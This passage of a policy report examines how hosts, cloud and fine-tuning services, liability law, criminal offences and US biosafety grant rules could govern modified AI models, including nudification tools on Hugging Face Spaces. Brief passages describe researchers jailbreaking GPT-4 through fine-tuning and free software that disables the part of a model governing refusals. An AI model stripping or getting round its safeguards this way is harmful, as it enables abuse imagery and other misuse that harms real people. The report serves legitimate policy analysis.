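### Tools that run on a host's own servers

Hugging Face also runs models for its users. A "Space" is a small application built around a model that anyone can use in a web browser. The builder chooses the model and writes the code, but the application often runs on Hugging Face's machines. In those cases, the objection that a host cannot control what happens to a downloaded file does not apply.

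In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European organisation AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied these Spaces in the summer of 2026. They tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest, giving each an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word instruction to make the person topless. Seven complied. Google's and OpenAI's own products mostly refuse such requests.

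They also used a language model to read the code of the most popular Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent checked their output for explicit material, and none checked the user's request or picture. To measure demand, they set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73 per cent were sexual. In 83 per cent of the sexual requests, users sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7 per cent, or around 50, involved a minor. Very few of the requests concerned recognisable people.

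The test of the nine models is simple and convincing, but the figures on demand need more caution. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider them a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. However, people who received an error message may have reworded their requests, which would inflate the count, and people whom ChatGPT had refused may have been especially likely to try an unknown tool. A language model sorted the requests, and humans checked only a sample. Some of the pictures may also have shown people who do not exist. Even if the true share were half as large, it would be a serious problem for the host.

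Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. This may well be true for code that thousands of developers have written in different ways, but a host can instead test each application from outside, as a user would. On 5 August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported a prototype that did this automatically and found Spaces capable of producing such images. The prototype weakens the claim that nothing could be done, though it does not show how many harmless tools a full system would flag by mistake.

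Governments reacted within days. Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police's reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). In the United States, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter in which its senior Democrat, Senator Margaret Hassan, asked Hugging Face to say by 20 August how it reviewed Spaces, how many it had removed and what prevented it from filtering them. Such a letter carries no penalty, but Hugging Face was about to agree to a $13 billion sale and had good reason to take it seriously.

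The AI Act's ban on AI nudification systems took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of the safeguards the ban requires. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, had presented the argument that the ban would miss its target because the tools do not need to be apps. That seems too pessimistic about Hugging Face's Spaces, which probably count as systems because, unlike a bare file of weights, they have a user interface.

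It is harder to say who its provider is. The ban is much easier to enforce if the provider includes the company whose servers run it, and not only the pseudonymous person who built it, since such people are usually difficult to find. Guidelines may help, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur* (2026).

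### Political takedowns and private pressure

Platforms can use their power to remove dangerous models to take down models that a government dislikes. In 2023, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the platform had removed several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice. Gorwa and Veale had identified two of them, one of which was named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a common way to mock Xi. A Hugging Face co-founder personally removed one model, saying that the underlying software's licence forbade political uses and that the site's own rules forbade impersonation without consent. Similar models of President Biden's voice stayed online.

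The removals came to light a few weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China was blocking its site. That timing is suspicious, but 404 Media did not show that China had asked for the removals or that the company hoped to please China. Perhaps people complained about only one set of models. Even so, the stated reasons applied equally to Biden, so they cannot explain the difference in treatment.

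Legal duties could make this problem worse. A host that can be fined for leaving up an illegal model, but not for removing a lawful one, will tend to remove anything doubtful. The Digital Services Act partly corrects for this by requiring hosts to give reasons and allow appeals, and ConductAtlas notes that users who disagree with Hugging Face's decisions can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute body. American law gives uploaders no comparable right. The sale to Nvidia is another worry, because Nvidia needs American permission to export its best chips and would like to sell more of them in China, so both governments may have some influence over the platform's owner. Huang has promised that the platform will stay open to models from every developer.

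Payment companies are a more extreme case. They changed Civitai's policy within weeks, faster than any legislature could have, but they were accountable to nobody for the decision. Civitai's users had no right to an explanation or an appeal. A bank could put the same pressure on a lawful model because its marketing department found the model distasteful.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues would legally require payment providers, app stores, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They would also require search engines to drop all results from a site once the authorities have seized it. These proposals would help the law reach sites that ignore European regulators but still need to be paid and found. Unlike informal pressure, a statutory duty also lets legislators define the forbidden material narrowly and give people a way to challenge mistakes. The Xi Jinping case is a reason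 to include that right of challenge from the start.

### Fine-tuning services and cloud providers

Some developers never download a model. They send their examples to a company such as OpenAI, which fine-tunes its own model on them and sells access to the result. This company is in a stronger position than any host because it sees the training data before the work begins, can test the finished model, knows who paid for it, and can withdraw it later, since the weights never leave its servers. Its checks are not perfect, and researchers have used OpenAI's service to get GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, but the company can improve its checks for every customer at once. It is therefore reasonable to require such companies to check the data and test the finished model. This duty is less effective for a service that trains an open-weight model and hands over the file, because the customer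 can do anything with it afterwards.

Cloud providers rent out computers and usually know much less than hosting platforms about what their customers do. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do. The companies would have had to collect details such as customers' names, addresses and means of payment, and to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department never issued a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty.

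The proposal would have helped mainly with large training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks and are hard to disguise. It would have done little about the people this section is about. It applied only to foreign customers, so it would not have covered an American startup. A foreign hobbyist would have had to give a name, which the police could have used after a crime, but the reporting duty would not have covered a small job. A cloud company cannot distinguish the $7 fine-tuning run described earlier from a student's homework or a business sorting its invoices without inspecting its customers' private data. A customer who objected to the identity check could also have rented from a provider in another country.

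Many small jobs do not need a rented computer at all. Suppose that a good gaming graphics card performs 5 × 10^13 useful operations a second, about an eighth of the rate assumed for the rented chip. The same run then takes:

(5 × 10^18) ÷ (5 × 10^13) = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

If the computer draws 450 watts, it uses less than 13 kilowatt-hours, which costs perhaps $2. Fitting the job into the card's memory may require training a LoRA instead of changing all the weights, but that is cheaper. Hawkins and colleagues report that making a LoRA of a particular person can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer machine. Removing refusals can be even easier. Andrew Arditi, a researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found with colleagues in 2024 that a small part of a model can determine whether it refuses. Free software now finds and disables that part automatically.

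No cloud company, payment firm or fine-tuning service sees any of this work. The electricity supplier sees slightly higher household use than usual, and the hobbyist's internet provider sees a large download. A platform can first intervene when the hobbyist uploads the finished model, so it cannot intervene at all if the hobbyist keeps the model for private use.

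## The case for relying on liability and criminal law

Platforms can't monitor a hobbyist who keeps a model on a home computer, but the hobbyist is still subject to ordinary law. Anyone the model injures can sue, and the police can investigate if making it was a crime. Neither requires a compute threshold or a register of developers, because these laws already apply to everyone in the country.

People who would rely on general law say its main advantage is that nobody has to examine three million repositories. Courts and police deal only with models that have hurt somebody or that someone plainly made for a criminal purpose, and harmless projects have no paperwork. Developers choose their own precautions, and the person who modified a model usually knows more about it than an official would. However, a lawsuit comes after the harm, and it works only if the injured person can prove who caused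 the harm and the defendant can pay.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm. Physical injury and property damage nearly always qualify, but purely financial loss often doesn't unless the two sides had a contract or a similarly close relationship.

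To decide whether there was a breach, American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Following common practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost its cargo. Most tugboats had none either, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo, so the court found a breach. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary safety standards for AI can already carry legal weight in American courts. By the same reasoning, the university laboratory could not defend itself merely by pointing out that few laboratories test protein-design models for misuse. The laboratory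 is also worth suing, because an employer normally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work.

The security startup is easy to sue if its tool crashes a client's network during a test. The contract creates a duty, the tool's logs probably record what happened, and the client can add up its losses. However, the contract may well cap what the startup has to pay.

A hospital would have a much harder case if a criminal bought the tool and used it to attack the hospital's network. English and American courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime, though they make exceptions, mainly where the defendant could foresee the crime and had some control over the criminal or the source of danger. A startup might fall within an exception if it sold to an anonymous buyer without checking anything, but probably not if the buyer had forged a client's permission.

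The main obstacle to a case against the hobbyist is causation. The attacker's computer may show which altered model they used, but often nobody will recover the computer. Even if someone does, a court will normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The hobbyist can answer that the attacker would have downloaded one of the thousands of similar models on the same site instead. Every other uploader could say the same, and the argument gets stronger as more people upload such models.

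The maintainer's liability depends partly on the library's licence. Common open-source licences provide the software "as is", without any promise that it works, and disclaim liability for damage. A company that accepted the licence and then lost money because of a bug would struggle to recover anything from the maintainer. The disclaimer is a weaker defence against a patient whose records were stolen through the same bug, because the patient never accepted the licence. But the patient would still have to persuade a court that an unpaid volunteer owed a duty to everyone whose data might pass through the software, which would be a large step for a court.

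The startup gets less protection from an "as is" clause. In England, for example, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to avoid liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. That rule does not apply to someone acting outside a business.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, a manufacturer has to pay for the damage a defective product causes even if it took reasonable care, so the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and extends these rules to software. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, before a correction in May 2026).

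The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product whether people download it or use it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It also states that information is not a product, and gives "the mere source code of software" as an example. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether a bare file of weights, which does nothing until other software runs it, is a product. A finished tool such as the startup's is much more clearly one.

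The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Many open-weight models do not meet the usual definition of open source, but those supplied non-commercially are still outside the directive, because it covers only products that reach the market or come into use through commercial activity. It therefore does not reach hobbyists who give weights away or volunteers who maintain libraries. It very probably does not reach university laboratories either, since the preamble presumes that non-profit organisations supply free and open-source software non-commercially.

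Giving a product away can still be commercial, for example when a company does it as part of a sponsorship campaign. The hobbyist would also lose the exclusion by charging for the software, or by taking users' personal data in exchange and using it for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

If a company builds a volunteer's software library into a product and sells it, a person injured by a defect in the library can sue the company but not the volunteer. This is sensible because the company earns money from the product and can test the library before using it.

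The startup is a manufacturer for two reasons. It sells the tool under its own name, which is enough by itself, and it may also have made a "substantial modification" to the original model. Where product-safety law has no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
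- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

This test identifies dangerous changes better than the AI Act's one-third rule because it does not depend on compute, so a $7 fine-tuning run could satisfy it. A person who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part they did not affect. That defence makes sense for a car with new brakes, but it is much harder to use for a model whose every weight has changed.

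The original developer might remain liable too. A modification counts as within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and many open-weight licences expressly allow fine-tuning. A court will have to decide whether such a licence is consent. A claimant could argue that it is, but the preamble supports the developer on a related question, since merely making it technically possible to connect another component does not amount to consent.

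### Defects, misuse and proof

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Warnings do not cure a defect. A manufacturer cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so an "as is" clause is no defence to a claim.

A manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage, so a company whose product lets a hacker in through a security flaw may have to pay in full. But the claimant must still show that the product was defective, and the preamble to the European Union's rules ties reasonably foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A security tool that helps a criminal break into a network has worked as designed, so the victim would have trouble showing that it was defective.

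A commercial app that makes fake nude images from photographs of real people is a more promising target for a liability claim. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the damage in question. The person in the photograph, who need not be a customer, could argue that the AI Act's ban on such apps is a rule of this kind. They would also have to show damage such as a medically recognised psychological injury, because the directive does not cover a loss of privacy alone.

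The directive helps claimants with evidence, which is often the hardest part of a case about AI. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant material, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

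These rules may matter less to the startup than to a company that sells to consumers. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used even partly for them. If the tool wipes a client's servers, the client has to rely on contract or negligence. But if it shuts down hospital equipment and a patient is injured, the patient can sue the startup under the directive.

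### National laws under the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three of the 27 as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

The Bundestag has since passed Germany's law, approving it in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). The law takes effect on 9 December and contains the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

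Delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so they have to use the existing national rules until their country passes its law. The national versions will also differ a little. Most countries let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may appeal to AI developers. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence.

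### Liability bills in Brussels and Washington

A second European law would have covered fault-based claims about AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new one. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. For now, negligence claims about AI depend on each country's law.

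In the United States, product liability rules are mostly set by the states, and courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a Character.AI chatbot go forward. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would settle the question by treating AI systems as products under federal law. The bill would let injured people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A company that substantially modified someone else's system could be liable as if it were the developer, so the bill would also cover firms outside the frontier companies that modify their systems in this way.

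A later Senate draft is narrower. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for AI developers. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of some unsafe models, subject to court challenge. The duty would apply only to the most advanced models, so it would not cover any of the four actors in this report.

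The senators' draft would override state AI laws. As of 14 September, they were still discussing how much power the government should have and had published no text, so nobody can tell whether the override would affect ordinary negligence claims against smaller developers.

### Defendants who cannot pay

Suppose that releasing a certain model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm, and that a $1,000 precaution would prevent it. The expected harm is:

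0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000

The precaution costs a tenth of that, so leaving it out is negligent under Hand's formula. Now suppose that the person releasing the model owns $50,000. A court can award $10 million, but it can't collect more than the defendant has. The most that this person can expect to pay is:

0.001 × $50,000 = $50

Someone who cared only about money would not spend $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $50. They would need at least $1 million in assets for the threat of a lawsuit to justify the precaution, even if every injured person sued and won. The chance of a successful claim makes a further difference:

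| Who releases the model | Assets at stake | Chance of a successful claim if harm occurs | Expected payment | Worth spending $1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Over $10 million | 100% | $10,000 | Yes |
| Startup | $600,000 | 50% | $300 | No |
| Hobbyist under a real name | $50,000 | 100% | $50 | No |
| Pseudonymous hobbyist | $50,000 | 5% | $2.50 | No |

The percentages and the startup's assets are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. The large company would also save money by leaving out the precaution if claimants succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Many people would take the precaution anyway because they don't want to hurt anyone, but they would probably do so without the threat of a lawsuit.

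Gomes reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic: liability gives commercial actors an incentive but does not address non-commercial misuse.

### Insurance

One possible reply is to require insurance, as most countries do for drivers. An insurer would need to charge at least $10,000 to cover this release, but much less if the developer had taken the precaution. The developer would then spend $1,000 on the precaution to save most of the premium, whatever their own assets were.

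Hobbyists will not voluntarily pay $10,000 for liability insurance to avoid an expected loss of $50. If the law required insurance, somebody would have to check for a policy before each upload and find the people who had none. That would require a register of developers, which relying on general law was supposed to make unnecessary. Insurers also usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and they would have few past claims to base a price on.

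Insurance is more realistic for the startup, because clients can demand it in their contracts. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the new kinds of claim under the directive, such as those for lost data and psychological injury. An insurer could then ask the startup how it tests its tool and screens its buyers.

Nuclear power is an example of what insurance can do in an industry with few operators. According to Kierans and colleagues, a 1957 American law, the Price-Anderson Act, caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can get compensation quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage itself. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for frontier developers, with a federal body certifying their safety practices. Such a scheme would be hard to extend to people who can make their product on a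 gaming computer.

### Suing someone richer

Injured people can also look for a wealthier defendant, such as the original developer, the host or a company that used the hobbyist's model. Commentators disagree about how much responsibility the original developer should bear. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise stay responsible for misuse of their systems. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) discusses regulatory duties rather than damages and favours matching responsibility to control. On that view, once a model's weights are public, much of the burden passes to whoever deploys it.

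The comparison with nuclear operators fits a company that keeps its weights on its own servers better than one that has published them. If courts held developers liable for every later change to an open-weight model, developers would most likely release fewer of them. It would be fairer to base a developer's liability on what it knew before release, including how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

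Hosts are a less promising target. American law largely protects them from claims over what their users upload. The European directive allows claims against some online marketplaces, but only if the site makes the product look like its own or that of a trader it controls, and then fails to name a responsible supplier within a month. Free weights from a hobbyist are not a commercial product, so the directive would not allow a claim against the host over them.

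Liability claims are most useful against a company that builds a hobbyist's model into its own product. The company has assets and chose to use the model, and the threat of paying damages gives it a reason to test the model first or choose a safer one. Hobbyists who want companies to use their models then have a reason to make them safer. Such claims have no effect on a model that only criminals use.

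If no solvent defendant exists, the directive lets member states compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. Such a scheme would help the victims but give the person who caused the harm no more reason to take care.

### Criminal law

Criminal law can reach people who have no money to pay damages, because they can still go to prison. The state pays for the investigation, and police can seize computers, obtain records from internet providers and ask other countries for help. But prosecutors have to prove their case to a higher standard than a civil claimant does.

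Police have already caught people who use AI to make child abuse images. In October 2024 a court in Bolton, England, jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included making and selling such images. Police became aware of him through his dealings with an undercover officer online. But he used image software rather than making it, and British law had no specific offence for making such tools.

In section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, Parliament made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a child sexual abuse image-generator. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A March amendment settled the definition of an image-generator as a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," such images (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

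A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a file of model weights on its own. In this respect it is broader than the AI Act's ban, which applies to complete systems. A LoRA trained to produce abuse images is covered even if its maker gave it away and nobody has used it.

Section 72 may not apply yet. In late August 2026, the official copy of the Act still marked it as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Nobody can be prosecuted under it until it comes into force, so its effect on the people who make these models is still unknown.

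The Act also makes it easier to test models legally. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the offence applies throughout the United Kingdom, and ministers can permit organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as finding out what a model can do. This could remove one obstacle for hosting platforms that want to check a suspicious upload.

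A parallel offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers tools for making fake intimate images of people. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that it likewise extends to programs, services and electronic information. Once these offences are in force, Britain will have the specific ban on such files that it lacked in 2025.

### Narrow bans and general duties of care

A ban on purpose-built tools is easier to enforce than a general duty of care because there is much less to prove. To prove negligence, a claimant must establish what a reasonable hobbyist would have done and trace a particular injury to a particular model. Under the British offence, prosecutors need only show what the tool is for and what the defendant did with it. The training pictures, the model's name, its sample images and the maker's messages can be evidence of its purpose. Police can also act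 before anyone uses the model.

People can also tell in advance whether they are breaking a narrow ban. A volunteer may not know what "reasonable care" requires for a software library with thousands of unknown users, but knows whether they have trained a model on abuse images. Few people outside testing and police work have a legitimate reason to want an exception. Since child abuse images are illegal in most countries, foreign police are more likely to cooperate on these cases than on breaches of one country's AI rules.

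A narrow ban's main weakness is that it misses general tools. A hobbyist who removes all of an image model's refusals makes it capable of producing abuse images along with everything else it previously refused. The hobbyist can say, perhaps truthfully, that they wanted uncensored fiction or art. Without abusive training data or an incriminating advertisement, prosecutors would find it hard to prove that the hobbyist had adapted the model for abuse. Parliament could widen the offence to cover any model capable of producing such images, but the offence would then catch ordinary image generators and many of their users.

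Britain's Computer Misuse Act already makes it an offence to supply a program intending that someone will use it for hacking, or believing that this is likely. The offence can reach a hobbyist who advertises a model to criminals, but belief is hard to prove if the hobbyist describes the same model as a research tool. A startup that sells a tool for breaking into networks could also face this charge, and its best defence may be its records of who bought the tool and whose permission they had to use it.

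A narrow ban that covers the protein-design laboratory would be even harder to write. A model that designs useful proteins may also be able to design toxins, even though the laboratory never intended that use. Parliament could ban models built to design weapons, but that ban would not require the laboratory to check what its own model can do.

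## Biosafety: do grant conditions reach work done without the grant?

A criminal ban on designing weapons would not make the protein-design laboratory check what its own model can do. For 50 years, American biosafety rules have required biologists to check their own experiments, mostly through conditions on federal grants. The government has gradually extended those conditions to research it does not fund, so the rules are probably the best evidence of how far a safety duty attached to a grant can reach.

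### The NIH Guidelines

In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for this work the following year. Institutions accept the guidelines as a condition of NIH funding, according to the agency's comparison of its current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026).

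Each institution must register with NIH an Institutional Biosafety Committee that reviews the research. The institution must report serious accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days. It must report some incidents immediately, such as a spill in a high-containment laboratory that may have exposed someone. Committees must also post the minutes of meetings held since June 2025 on a public website, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

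The NIH guidelines cover all recombinant DNA research at an institution, whoever pays for it. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year from NIH, and a private foundation gives one of its biologists $100,000 to modify a bacterium. Even if the foundation has no safety requirements, the university risks losing its NIH funding if the biologist skips the biosafety committee's review. If the guidelines covered only NIH's own grants, the biologist could avoid them by using the foundation's money for the riskiest experiments.

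NIH now wants to replace the guidelines with a broader policy. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) covers laboratory research on natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms. It would apply to all such research at an institution that receives any NIH funding. NIH also asked the public how to encourage "voluntary compliance" at institutions it does not fund, since it has no grant to withhold from them.

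### Select agents

The select agent rules do not depend on grants. After someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress required anyone who possesses certain pathogens and toxins to register with the government. The list has several dozen entries, including anthrax and the Ebola virus. Laboratories must accept inspections, and the FBI checks the background of everyone with access. Anyone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registration can face up to five years in prison, whether they work at a university, at a company or at home.

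Even these rules depend heavily on honest reporting. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a disease caused by a listed bacterium. Inspectors did not find the case, and the university reported it only after an outside group uncovered it a year later. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended the university's select agent research, and the university paid a $1 million fine, a penalty severe enough to get other universities' attention.

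The list also limits the rules' reach. A laboratory can see from it exactly which samples it must register, but someone who makes an unlisted microbe more dangerous may have nothing to register.

### Laboratories without grants

In December 2022 a city code-enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse housed an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold medical test kits. Officials found nearly a thousand mice, along with containers labelled with the names of pathogens, including HIV and the malaria parasite.

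The company had no NIH grant, so the guidelines did not apply. The CDC found no select agents, but it relied on labels and did not test the samples. Federal prosecutors brought charges over test kits and false statements against the man who ran the company, and the city used its building and health codes to clear the site. Workplace-safety law applies to private laboratories, but no federal agency keeps a general register of them, so officials found this one by chance.

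Community biology laboratories, such as Genspace in New York, are shared workshops where amateurs pay to use equipment and take classes. They are easy to find because they advertise for members. They work mostly with harmless microbes, and most have written their own safety rules. The FBI has built contacts with them since about 2009 so that members know whom to call if something worries them.

Suppliers have some influence over amateurs too. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes checking a customer's institutional affiliation, even for a harmless order, as best practice for companies that sell synthetic DNA. This gives amateurs a practical reason to join a community laboratory, which can expel members who ignore its rules.

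### Dual-use policies from 2012 to 2024

Another concern besides accidents is dual-use research, which produces knowledge or materials that could help someone cause harm as well as good. A federal policy of March 2012 required funding agencies to look for such research in their own portfolios. It followed a dispute over two studies that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The dispute also raised questions about export licences. A second policy, published in the Federal Register (2014), required research institutions to identify and review the same kinds of research.

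The 2014 policy covered seven types of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins. An institution that received federal money for life sciences research had to review these experiments even when someone else paid for them. In 2017 the government added guidance on reviewing work with potential pandemic pathogens before funding it.

A 2024 policy combined these rules and greatly extended the list of pathogens and experiments. COGR, an association of research universities, complained of "substantial new burdens" on researchers and administrators. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement and for a pause in dangerous research in the meantime.

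### The July 2026 policy

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. Examples include helping a virus spread, making it resistant to treatment, and rebuilding an extinct virus. The policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged.

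Before applying for a federal grant, a researcher must decide whether the project fits or might fit this definition, and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the researcher must analyse the risks and benefits with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who know the relevant science. If an agency then wants to fund the project, the committee and the researcher prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. A single independent review body, set up by the government, reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Researchers who later find that their work may have become dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours.

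Most researchers will attest that their work is not dangerous. The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of these attestations each year, but it will probably audit far fewer. If agencies seriously considered 20,000 proposals a year, a 25 per cent audit would mean 5,000 reviews, or 20 every working day, which the body would struggle to complete.

Even a low rate could deter someone who depends on federal grants. A researcher who deliberately gives a false answer can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. For a biologist who receives $1 million a year, that is a loss of $5 million. With only a 2 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected loss is:

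0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

The same calculation gives zero for the company in Reedley, which had no federal research funding to lose.

The government may treat a researcher's violation as the university's, so the university has a reason to check researchers' answers. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording supports claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who lied to get federal money. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so a colleague who knows that an attestation is false may be a bigger threat than the auditors.

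### How far the policy extends beyond the grant

The duties depend on both who pays for the project and where it takes place:

| Research | Screening | If the research is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A federally funded project | Required | The researcher must stop and report it |
| A privately funded project at an institution with federal life-science funding | Required | The institution must report it every year and is "strongly encouraged" to have procedures for stopping it |
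| Any project at an institution without federal funding | Encouraged | The institution is encouraged to supervise it in the same way |

The policy clearly requires screening and reporting for privately funded work at a university, but it is less clear that the university must stop a dangerous experiment. Another passage in the policy requires institution-wide policies for "identifying and addressing" such research, which could mean more than filing a report. By contrast, NIH's draft biosafety policy would require institutions to ensure that privately funded research follows the same safety rules as NIH's own.

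An institution without federal funding faces hardly any pressure to follow the policy. Ignoring it may count against the institution if it later applies for federal grants or contracts. That might worry a young biotechnology company, but not one that never intends to apply. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping this research at all American organisations will require further legislation.

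### Objections and guidance

Many scientists object to the policy's wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy will confuse researchers about what the government will fund. One such supporter, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall argued that it would discourage all research on infectious disease.

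Events after the 2025 order give their concern some basis. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects stopped because they might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The pause also stopped some antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), specialists warn that restricting carefully supervised research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

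The new policy is vague partly by design. Earlier policies listed particular pathogens, which researchers could look up, but a list misses anything its writers did not foresee. The new policy covers any pathogen, and researchers are asked to judge the likely result of their work. An experiment has the "potential" to be dangerous if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and honest experts could easily disagree about what that means. Legislators regulating AI face a similar choice between a compute threshold, which is easy to check, and a test of what a model can do.

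Guidance from the agencies could settle some of these questions. The policy required the guidance by 17 November 2026 and the review body by 18 October. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body were in place. In September, NIH's website still described those projects as waiting for the agency's requirements.

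### The exemption for computational work

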